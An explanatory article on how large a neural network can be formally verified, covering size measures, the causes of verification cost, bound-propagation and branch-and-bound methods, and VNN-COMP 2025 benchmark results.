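# How large a neural network can be formally verified, and how large deployed ones are

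## What a verifier proves, and how network size is measured

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses an aircraft collision avoidance system that its developers tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A neural network doing the same job could pass that many tests and still give a wrong advisory for an untested input. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove the requirement for the whole set or to find an input that breaks it.

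For a small network, such as a controller of a few hundred neurons, a verifier can prove that a simulated vehicle reaches its goal and stays out of forbidden regions throughout a manoeuvre. Why not do the same for the network that drives a car?

Driving networks are usually said to be too big to verify formally. That is roughly right, and the problem also affects much smaller networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls scalability the central obstacle to verifying neural controllers, because current solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications. But network size can be measured in several ways, and which of two networks is bigger can depend on the measure.

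### The verification question

Researchers call a single verification question an instance. It consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property that the outputs should have, and a time limit. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the question for a network N, an input set φ and an output set ψ as:

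for every x in φ, N(x) lies in ψ.

Verifiers usually attack it from the other side and look for an x in φ whose output falls outside ψ. Such an x is a counterexample and refutes the property. A proof that no such x exists establishes it. (Competition results label the first outcome "sat" and the second "unsat", after the satisfiability solvers of mathematical logic. This reads backwards to most newcomers, since "unsat" is the good news.)

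The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks as a prototype replacement that fits in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Katz and colleagues checked whether a network ever advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and proved that none of the 42 networks this property covers does so. Their verifier ran out of time on another property, that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, and it found a counterexample to a third property.

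"Directly ahead" is easy to write down here because the inputs are physical quantities, and a range for each of them describes the situation. Camera images offer nothing so convenient. No simple set of pixel values contains all the pictures of a pedestrian in the road and no others. For image networks, researchers therefore mostly check local robustness, the property that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given input. If the network assigns class t to an image x, and ε is the largest permitted change to any one input value, the property is:

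the highest-scoring class of N(x′) is t, for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε.

With ε = 1/255, a common choice, each colour value in the picture can independently rise or fall by up to one brightness step. A proof covers only that picture and the variations within this range, so each new picture needs its own proof.

How far to trust a verdict depends on the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Some tools are sound but incomplete, and others are neither. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, had entrants of both kinds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, has a sound but incomplete design. It first searches for a counterexample, then computes guaranteed limits on the outputs, and answers "unknown" when those limits are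 too loose to decide. SobolBox is neither sound nor complete. It samples the network, pushes the samples towards extreme outputs, and reports the property as proved if none of those outputs breaks it. It also answers "unknown" when its analysis is inconclusive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the tool author's description of SobolBox's "proved" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. They are unsound because, as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed search for counterexamples does not imply that the property holds. The competition's scoring penalises wrong answers heavily. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for no answer, and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

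A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every instance only if it has unlimited time, and in practice instances have time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property. A complete verifier can therefore run out of time before it decides an instance, and this often happens on larger networks.

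All of this concerns a single pass through the network, which is why researchers call it open-loop verification. A controller acts again and again, though, and each action changes what it will see next. Closed-loop verification takes the controlled system into account as well, so that, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes it, the specification concerns the states of a plant model ("plant" being the control engineer's word for the thing under control). Akinwande and colleagues write one time step as:

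next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + disturbance) × δ

Here x is the current state, u is the neural controller, F describes how the system moves by itself, B describes how the controller's output affects that motion, and δ is the length of the step. The property requires every trajectory to reach a goal set and to avoid an unsafe set at every step. Unrolled over time, the problem contains a copy of the controller for each step, so a 300-neuron controller over 50 steps becomes 15,000 neurons, plus 50 copies of the dynamics. VNN-COMP problems are mostly open-loop, while another competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for closed-loop problems. A proof that a car drives safely would have to be closed-loop, and if the network works from camera images, the proof would also need a model of what the camera sees.

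### What one can count

Parameters, the learned weights and biases, are the figure everybody quotes. For ACAS Xu the count is short enough to do by hand. Each network has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs, and every neuron has one weight for each value in the layer before it, plus one bias:

(5×50 + 50) + 5×(50×50 + 50) + (50×5 + 5) = 300 + 12,750 + 255 = 13,305.

All 45 networks together have 598,725 parameters, or about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, which agrees with the 3-megabyte figure above.

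Network size can also be measured in neurons. The nonlinear neurons matter most to a verifier, because ordinary linear programming could solve the problem if the network computed only weighted sums. In ACAS Xu, as in most networks in this field, the nonlinear neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of them, or about 44 parameters per neuron.

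That ratio varies widely. VGG-16, an image classifier that VNN-COMP includes as a test of scale, has 138 million parameters. Its first layer is convolutional, which means that it slides a set of small filters across the picture and reuses the same weights at every position. Each of the 64 filters has 3×3×3 = 27 weights and one bias, so the layer has 1,792 parameters. But it applies every filter at each of 224×224 positions and produces a separate neuron each time, so it has 3,211,264 ReLU neurons.

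Near the other end of the network the proportions reverse. The first fully connected layer links 25,088 values to 4,096 neurons and needs 102.8 million parameters to do it. The three fully connected layers together hold 89% of the network's parameters and 8,192 of its roughly 13.6 million ReLU neurons, which is less than a tenth of one per cent. Somebody who deleted them would report a network almost ten times smaller, and a verifier would still have nearly every neuron to deal with. (These layer counts follow by arithmetic from the standard VGG-16 layout.)

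Plain fully connected networks show the effect on a smaller scale. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses the same design, seven hidden layers of 250 ReLU neurons, for small greyscale digits and for small colour photographs. Both networks have 1,750 ReLU neurons, but the digit network has 575,260 parameters and the photograph network has 1,147,260. The extra parameters are all weights connecting the image to the first layer.

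Even the full neuron count often overstates the work, because a verifier has to consider two cases only for unstable neurons, those whose input can be either positive or negative within the input set. For example, if a neuron receives 2x − 1 and x ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, its input is between 0.2 and 0.6, so it is always on and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. If x ranges from 0 to 1, the same neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, and the verifier has to consider both cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that once their verifier had split about 10% of the ReLU neurons into cases, tighter limits determined which case applied to each of the others.

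The number of unstable neurons probably tracks difficulty best, since each one can double the number of cases. Kaulen and colleagues describe the Relusplitter benchmark, which makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that some stable neurons become unstable while its output stays the same for every input. A network's description alone doesn't determine the number of unstable neurons, which also depends on the input set and, in practice, on how tightly the verifier can bound each neuron's input.

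Depth, the number of layers, matters because any slack in the limits computed for one layer carries into the next. Papers count layers differently. Katz and colleagues count 8 in an ACAS Xu network, including input and output, while Kaulen and colleagues count 6.

Effective input dimension is the number of input values that may vary in an instance. It also depends more on the instance than on the network. VGG-16 takes 150,528 input values, but the VNN-COMP properties for it range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every value. The way a property is encoded can also inflate the figure. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when a camera shifts or turns very slightly, which is a one-dimensional change, but the benchmark encodes each movement as separate limits for every pixel, so the verifier has to handle 5,376 varying inputs. Other benchmarks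 reduce the figure by putting an image generator in front of the network under test, so that five numbers control the whole picture. The proof then covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

Then there is the kind of operation. A ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so once a verifier has fixed the sign of its input, what remains is linear. Sigmoid, softmax and sine curves have no straight pieces, and no finite number of splits makes them linear. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 parameters, after their designers cut down the layers and attention heads to give verifiers a chance, and the best tool in 2025 still decided only 62.5% of those instances. (The designers had also removed the easy ones, so this exaggerates the difficulty somewhat.)

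### When the smaller network is harder

The disagreement between these measures is at its starkest in two VNN-COMP benchmarks. One contains two-level lattice networks, a special architecture, with up to 67 million parameters and 2 inputs. The other is a residual network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with 3.6 million parameters and 9,408 varying inputs. (Kaulen and colleagues describe its pictures as 64×64 in three colours, which would make 12,288 values. The figure of 9,408 matches a 56×56 picture, so the designers may have cropped them.)

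The lattice network has almost nineteen times as many parameters as the TinyImageNet network, but many of them are zeros, which appear when the designers stack the network's separate branches into the fully connected form that most tools require. It is easier to verify mainly because it has only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into pieces. Dividing each side into a hundred parts makes 10,000 small squares, and the network behaves much more simply on each one than on the whole. Halving the range of each of the TinyImageNet network's 9,408 inputs just once would make 2^9408 pieces, a number with 2,833 digits. A verifier has to split on that network's unstable neurons instead, and there may be a great many of them. In 2025, five of the seven tools decided every lattice instance, while the best result on TinyImageNet was 87.5%.

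Other differences between the two benchmarks also affect their difficulty. Lattice networks are known to suit fast algorithms, and the random properties in that benchmark lean towards cases with a counterexample, which is often quick to find. The TinyImageNet designers filtered out images that a basic method could already verify. High input dimension does not guarantee a hard instance. If ε is small enough, nearly all the neurons stay stable, and the proof may be easy even when thousands of inputs vary. Still, ranking these two benchmarks by parameter count alone would put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

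For that reason network sizes from here on appear as parameters, neurons and effective input dimension together, wherever the figures are known. For the networks above they are:

| Network | Parameters | ReLU neurons | Effective input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (each of 45) | 13,305 | 300 | 5 |
| Seven-layer classifier, digits | 575,260 | 1,750 | 784 |
| Seven-layer classifier, colour photographs | 1,147,260 | 1,750 | 3,072 |
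| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | not given | 9,408 |
| Largest two-level lattice network | 67 million, many of them zero | not given | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 13.6 million | up to 150,528 |

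## Why verification cost rises with network size

Larger networks take more time and memory to verify for three reasons. The number of cases to examine can double with each unstable neuron, the computed bounds on neuron values get looser from one layer to the next, and the matrices can become too large for the machine's memory. A method that helps with one of these problems often doesn't help with the others, and sometimes makes them worse.

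### What the worst case implies

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network and looking at the output, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is hard.

The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification question. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". One way to do the translation is to write true as 1 and false as 0, and to give each clause its own ReLU neuron. For the clause above,

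1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Another neuron for each variable excludes the values between 0 and 1, because A − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1. An input that gives 1 for every clause and 0 for every variable is then a solution of the logic problem. With 100 variables and 400 clauses this takes 500 neurons, less than a third of the number in the seven-layer digit classifier.

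A complete verifier that was always fast could therefore be used to solve every other problem in the family quickly, which few computer scientists expect to be possible. But the result concerns the hardest possible networks, and doesn't establish how hard it is to verify a network that has been trained for a task.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so trying every on-off combination would mean 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. For one of the properties about an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex (the verifier of Katz and colleagues) split a neuron into cases 52,080 times over 42 networks, an average of about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network. Another property, which concerned a single network, took 548,496 splits and 50 hours. All these networks are the same size, so the difference came from the property and the particular weights.

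General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested several on eight simple properties, with a four-hour limit for each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, finished three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Its logs showed that it failed whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex decided all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. In practice, verification time depends largely on how much a verifier can settle before it has to split.

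### Limits on every neuron

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, shows how this works. It begins with bound propagation, which means computing guaranteed lower and upper limits on neuron values, layer by layer.

The simplest version uses intervals. If the inputs of a layer y = Wx + b lie between l and u, then

W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ y ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The lowest possible output combines each positive weight with the lowest value of its input and each negative weight with the highest. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. All this costs little more than running the network twice.

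Intervals treat neurons as independent even when they share inputs, which can make the output interval too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1. One neuron computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂, another computes y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is y₁ + y₂. Each neuron can take any value in [−2, 2], so the interval for the output is [−4, 4]. But x₂ cancels in the sum, so the output is 2x₁ and its true range is [−2, 2].

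CROWN, a method from 2018, gets the right answer here because it works with formulas instead of numbers. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons, until only the inputs are left. It substitutes numbers only at the end, after x₂ has cancelled.

That example has no ReLUs, and a ReLU is not linear. If its input x can be anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

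λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at the limits x = l and x = u. It is furthest above the graph at x = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For a neuron with l = −2 and u = 2, that gap is 1.

Now add a ReLU to each of the two neurons, so that the output is z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), and suppose that the property to prove is that z never exceeds 2.5. The property is true, since z actually ranges from 0 to 2. Intervals give [0, 4] and prove nothing. The upper line for each neuron is y/2 + 1, so CROWN gets

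z ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than 4, and still not a proof.

The lower line's slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1, and the choice can change the limit considerably. The lower limit on z is −2 with λ = 1 for both neurons, but rises to the exact value, 0, with λ = 0. α-CROWN makes the slope for each unstable neuron an adjustable number α and improves all of them together by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. Every slope in this range gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any point and remain sound.

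### Splitting into cases

If the limits are still too loose, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into one subproblem where the neuron is on and one where it is off, and computes limits for each. The neuron is linear in both subproblems, so it needs no enclosing lines. The verifier drops any subproblem it can prove and splits the others again.

In the example, suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, z equals ReLU(y₂), which is at most 2, and the subproblem is finished. If it is on, the limit is y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits on the second neuron. With both neurons on, z = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With only the first one on, z = y₁ ≤ 2. The verifier therefore proves the property by finishing three subproblems, rather than one for each of the four possible combinations of on and off.

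Each split also adds a constraint on the inputs. When both neurons are on, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least zero. Their sum, 2x₁, must then also be at least zero, although it can be as low as −2 over the whole input square. β-CROWN finds such combinations automatically by attaching a multiplier β to each split and adjusting the β values along with the α values. Earlier verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem, which is slow. β-CROWN uses batched matrix multiplication instead, so a GPU can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

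Even so, k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k cases. Thirty allow about a billion, and forty about a trillion. In the worst case, doubling a computer's speed lets it handle only one more unstable neuron in the same time. Real searches finish most branches early, as the ACAS Xu figures show, and tighter limits let them finish earlier.

### Looseness that builds up with depth

Suppose the two-neuron layer above repeats twenty times with no ReLUs in between. Each pair of layers doubles the inputs, so the true outputs stay within ±1,024. The interval limits double at every layer and end at ±1,048,576, which is 1,024 times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that interval widths grow roughly as ρ^k over k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius (the largest growth factor under repeated multiplication) of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. In the example, ρ is 2.

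CROWN would be exact on those twenty layers, because they are linear. With ReLUs it accumulates slack too, only more slowly. To draw the two lines around a neuron it needs limits l and u on that neuron's input, and the further apart they are, the larger the gap between the lines. That gap loosens the limits in the next layer, which widens the gaps there, and so on. (In closed-loop problems the slack also builds up from one control step to the next.)

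Loose bounds also increase the number of cases, because the verifier may have to split on neurons that only appear unstable under those bounds. Certified training reduces this problem by producing networks whose bounds stay tight.

One remedy would be to recompute the limits on all the hidden neurons after each split, since every split narrows the possibilities. Existing verifiers mostly don't do this, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), because hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so the recomputation takes far more time than the tighter limits save. On a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, it can take 10 seconds for a single subproblem, and a search may have millions of subproblems. Verifiers therefore compute the hidden limits once at the start and then mainly refine the limits on the output, so any slack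 in the hidden limits remains throughout the search.

### Memory

CROWN's formulas also take up space. To bound every neuron in a layer as a linear function of the inputs, a verifier needs a matrix with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. For VGG-16 and its first layer, that is

3,211,264 × 150,528 ≈ 483 billion entries,

or about 1.9 terabytes at 4 bytes each. The lower and upper limits can each need such a matrix. The GPU that α,β-CROWN used in the 2025 competition has 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so a single matrix would fill eighty of them.

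Almost all those entries are zeros. Each first-layer neuron takes input from only a 3×3 patch of the image, so its row has at most 27 nonzero entries. A verifier that stores only the patches needs about 350 megabytes. It could skip the matrix for this layer, because no ReLU comes before it and plain interval bounds are exact.

The patches grow with depth. By the last convolutional layer, a patch can be 196 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, and one neuron can depend on up to 115,248 of the 150,528 input values. That layer has only 100,352 neurons, but its matrix could still take up to 46 gigabytes, compared with 60 if all the zeros were stored, so convolutional structure no longer helps much. The verifier can compute the rows in batches and keep only the resulting limits, which saves memory but takes more time. It can also skip neurons that quick interval calculations have already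 shown to be stable. An instance is far easier if only one pixel changes, because the matrix then has three columns.

Verification can also be split across multiple GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models to α,β-CROWN. Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound matrices among the GPUs, and each GPU does part of the calculation. Fully sharded storage divides only the weights. Each GPU assembles one layer's full weights when it needs them, does the whole calculation for that layer, and then frees the memory.

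Their memory model covers a network of d layers, each h neurons wide, on P GPUs. If C bound matrices are in memory at the same time, the peak number of entries per GPU is roughly:

- on a single GPU, (d + C)h²
- with tensor parallelism, (d + C)h²/P
- with fully sharded storage, (d/P + 1 + C)h²

The 1 in the last formula stands for the layer that the GPU has temporarily assembled. Fully sharded storage does not reduce the C term, so each extra GPU helps less than the one before.

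The model's estimate for tensor parallelism was close. On two GPUs, peak memory fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. The test network had over a billion weights, almost eight times as many parameters as VGG-16, but they all belonged to a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The test measured memory, and a network that shallow avoids the main weakness of tensor parallelism.

That weakness appears in deeper networks. Tensor parallelism relieves the memory constraint, but computing good limits on the hidden neurons would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for those neurons instead. They tested this on three digit classifiers from VNN-COMP, all 256 neurons wide. The two-layer network had the same limits as on a single GPU, apart from rounding. The lower limits were off by as much as 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six. The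 limits were still sound, but a verifier has to show that one class scores higher than another, which is practically hopeless with an error of several hundred in the scores.

Fully sharded storage performs exactly the same arithmetic as a single GPU, and the limits were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on networks with layers at least 4,096 neurons wide. The model predicts a fall of only 12 to 21% for four layers, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest that the single-GPU runs had overheads that the model omits. On networks up to 1,024 neurons wide, the memory needed to reassemble the weights cancelled the saving.

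Those savings came from computing limits once, without splitting, and they disappeared during branch and bound. The verifier needs a separate α for each unstable neuron in each subproblem in the batch, and for each quantity it is bounding. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights take about 1.5 megabytes and the α values about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier handles 4,096 subproblems at once. Dividing the weights between two GPUs raised peak memory slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes per GPU. An early version of this comparison showed a 27-fold advantage for two GPUs, but the researchers then noticed that the two setups were processing different amounts of work.

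The second GPU again saved nothing on a larger image classifier, a residual network for the 100-class CIFAR-100 photographs, which has about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of α values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the α values are the bottleneck in branch and bound and suggest dividing them among GPUs next. They tested their method on only two GPUs, so how it behaves on eight is unknown.

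A verifier can reduce this memory by processing fewer subproblems at a time. With 512 instead of 4,096, verifying the digit classifier took only 212 megabytes. But the GPU then gets through fewer subproblems in each pass, so the verifier is more likely to run out of time on a hard instance.

### Cutting planes

The enclosing lines treat each neuron separately. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that links several neurons and excludes combinations that the lines allow. To write cuts, the verifier assigns each unstable neuron a number s that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The relaxed problem also lets s take values in between, so it includes many states that the real network can never be in. A valid cut removes some of these states but no real ones, which tightens the limits and reduces the number of splits the verifier needs.

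*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which made it possible to use arbitrary cutting planes in bound propagation. An ordinary mixed-integer solver (a program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) generates the cuts on the CPU, with its own branching switched off, while the GPU works through the subproblems. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, averaging under 5 seconds per instance. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in VNN-COMP 2021.

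The mixed-integer solver has to encode the whole network, however, and on a large one it may not produce any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, found this on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN verified 119 instances with these cuts and 119 without them. On TinyImageNet it verified 134 with them and 135 without. (They put these networks at 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, while the 2025 competition report gives 3.6 million for its TinyImageNet network, so the two either describe different networks or count differently.)

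Their own method, BICCOS, takes its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

holds everywhere. In general, if a finished subproblem has the neurons in set A on and those in set B off, the cut is

(sum of s over A) − (sum of s over B) ≤ |A| − 1.

In this form, the cut doesn't help the rest of the same search. If the verifier split on neuron 1 first, neuron 1 is on in every subproblem on the other side of that split, so the inequality already holds there. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least and checking whether the proof still works. If turning neuron 3 off was enough by itself, the cut becomes s₃ = 1, and the verifier can skip every remaining subproblem in which neuron 3 is off. BICCOS also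 starts with several small searches that split on different neurons, because a cut from one search is valid in all the others.

With these cuts, the count rose to 125 on CIFAR-100 and 140 on TinyImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 classifier (CNN-B-Adv), α,β-CROWN verified 47.5% of images without cuts, 49% with the solver's cuts and 54.5% with BICCOS. At most 65% could be provable. Cutting planes tighten the relaxation, which reduces the number of cases to check. They don't tighten the bounds on hidden neurons computed at the start of the search, and they don't reduce memory use.

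### Clipping

Clip-and-Verify goes after those hidden limits. In the two-neuron example, the first calculation gave z ≤ x₁ + 2. That fell short of proving z ≤ 2.5 for the whole square, but it did prove it wherever x₁ is 0.5 or less. Only the strip from x₁ = 0.5 to x₁ = 1 remains. On that strip both neurons have limits −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8y + 0.4, and

z ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

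The property now follows without a single split.

Relaxed clipping, the faster of the two versions, uses each inequality that the verifier already has, whether from an unfinished bound or from a split, to shrink the box of possible inputs. It then puts the smaller box into the stored formulas for the hidden neurons. This takes 0.3 seconds on the network that needed 10 seconds for a full recomputation. Complete clipping applies the inequalities directly to the limits of selected neurons, which gives tighter results but takes more computation. It relies on a special-purpose GPU routine that took 0.0028 seconds per round in a test where Gurobi took 2.47 seconds.

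Zhou, Chavez and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with and without complete clipping on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems with clipping | Time without clipping | Time with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (networks for computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

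The number of subproblems fell by 96%, 79% and 52% on the three benchmarks. Each subproblem now takes longer, so the time fell much less, and on nn4sys it nearly doubled. Relaxed clipping worked better on nn4sys and brought the time down to about 1,170 seconds. ACAS Xu gained one verified instance, and the other two benchmarks gained none.

Clipping made more difference on problems that had previously been too hard to verify. One was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor stable over a large range of starting states. α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems. For a version with a larger range of states, verification finished within three days only with complete clipping.

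The gains were smaller on the larger image classifiers. Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of verified instances from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100, out of at most 168 that could be provable, and from 138 to 144 out of 157 on TinyImageNet. BICCOS alone did slightly worse in these runs than in those of Zhou, Brix and colleagues. Clipping reduces both looseness and the number of cases, but it does not address the memory problem. Its best result was the 96% reduction on lsnc, a factor of about 27. If every additional unstable neuron doubled the number of cases, that reduction would offset fewer than five additional unstable neurons.

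## Network sizes in VNN-COMP, and which instances are solved

VNN-COMP gives verifiers much less time than the three days allowed in those quadrotor tests. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 200 pictures, and the time limits of its instances can add up to at most six hours. Its designers decide how to divide the time, and Kaulen and colleagues give the examples of six instances with an hour each and 100 instances with 3.6 minutes each. Many designers choose a large number of short instances. In 2025 the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks each had 200 instances with 100 seconds apiece, and safeNLP, which tests small sentence classifiers, had 1,080 with 20 seconds apiece.

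### Machines, votes and tuning

All the tools run on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. A team can choose 64 processor cores and no GPU, or fewer cores and one GPU. In 2025, four of the seven teams chose a machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU and three chose one without a GPU. No machine had more than one GPU, so the competition doesn't test methods that split a network across several GPUs.

The teams also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if fewer do but at least one does. In 2025 there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers score both tracks, but the overall ranking covers only the regular one, so it leaves out VGG-16, the vision transformers, the traffic sign classifiers and Yolo, an object detector.

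A team has little reason to vote for a network that its tool can't process, which may be why the extended track contains so many unusual architectures. The track also includes small networks, such as those in the stability benchmark LSNC-ReLU, which have only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN was the only tool to decide any LSNC-ReLU instances.

Teams see the networks before they submit their tools. For the 2026 edition, scheduled for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for the tools' final scripts, which leaves more than seven weeks for tuning. Teams don't know exactly which instances they will face. According to the competition's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, benchmark designers have to supply a program that generates instances from a random seed. Teams can therefore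 tune a tool to a particular network, but not to a particular image. The developers of PyRAT and NNV, two of the 2025 entrants, describe choosing different methods for different benchmarks. The same tools may do worse on a network that nobody has tuned them for.

Wooding also announced that the 2026 edition would follow similar procedures to the previous few. The sizes and results below are those of 2025.

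### Which networks entered

The table lists 13 of the 25 benchmarks, roughly in order of their largest network. All figures except those for Yolo come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective input dimension | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | regular |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | extended |
| Collins RUL CNN | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | regular |
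| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | extended |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | extended |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | regular |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | regular |
| Metaroom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | regular |
| Yolo | unclear | up to 8,112 | extended |
| NN4Sys | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | regular |
| Two-level lattice (TLL) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | regular |
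| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | regular |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | extended |

The published Yolo entry lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 varying inputs. These figures are almost identical to those in the NN4Sys entry and look like a copying error. The Yolo network takes a colour picture of 52×52 pixels, or 8,112 input values, and its properties allow changes to the picture itself. The parameter count is probably wrong too, since the benchmark's designers describe a single network whose main part they replaced with a much smaller one.

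Some of the other input dimensions in the table are upper limits on how many inputs can vary. The Collins RUL networks, which predict how long an aircraft component will last, take 400 to 800 sensor readings, but their robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of them vary. These instances are therefore closer to ACAS Xu than their input dimensions would suggest.

Some of the larger parameter counts result from adapting a network's design to the verification tools. The lattice networks contain many zeros for this reason. NN4Sys includes networks that look up records in a database. These were originally trees of small networks, in which the first network chose which one to use next. Verifiers couldn't handle that choice, so the designers trained one larger network to do the whole job. The cGAN benchmark joins a network that generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance to one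 that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the two distances roughly agree. The parameter count includes the generator.

### Proved, refuted and left open

Entering a network in the competition only requires submitting it. The next table shows how α,β-CROWN, the 2025 winner, performed on the large and camera-like benchmarks. The last column gives the best result among the other tools, counting both proofs and counterexamples. It excludes some answers from NNV, for reasons explained below.

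| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Left open | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 | NeuralSAT, 112 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 | NeuralSAT, 153 |
| Metaroom | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 | NeuralSAT, 99 |
| cGAN | 21 | 9 | 12 | 0 | NeuralSAT and PyRAT, 21 |
| Two-level lattice | 32 | 15 | 17 | 0 | four tools, 32 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 | PyRAT, 83 |
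| Yolo | 72 | 61 | 0 | 11 | NeuralSAT, 52 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 | none |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | PyRAT, 6 |
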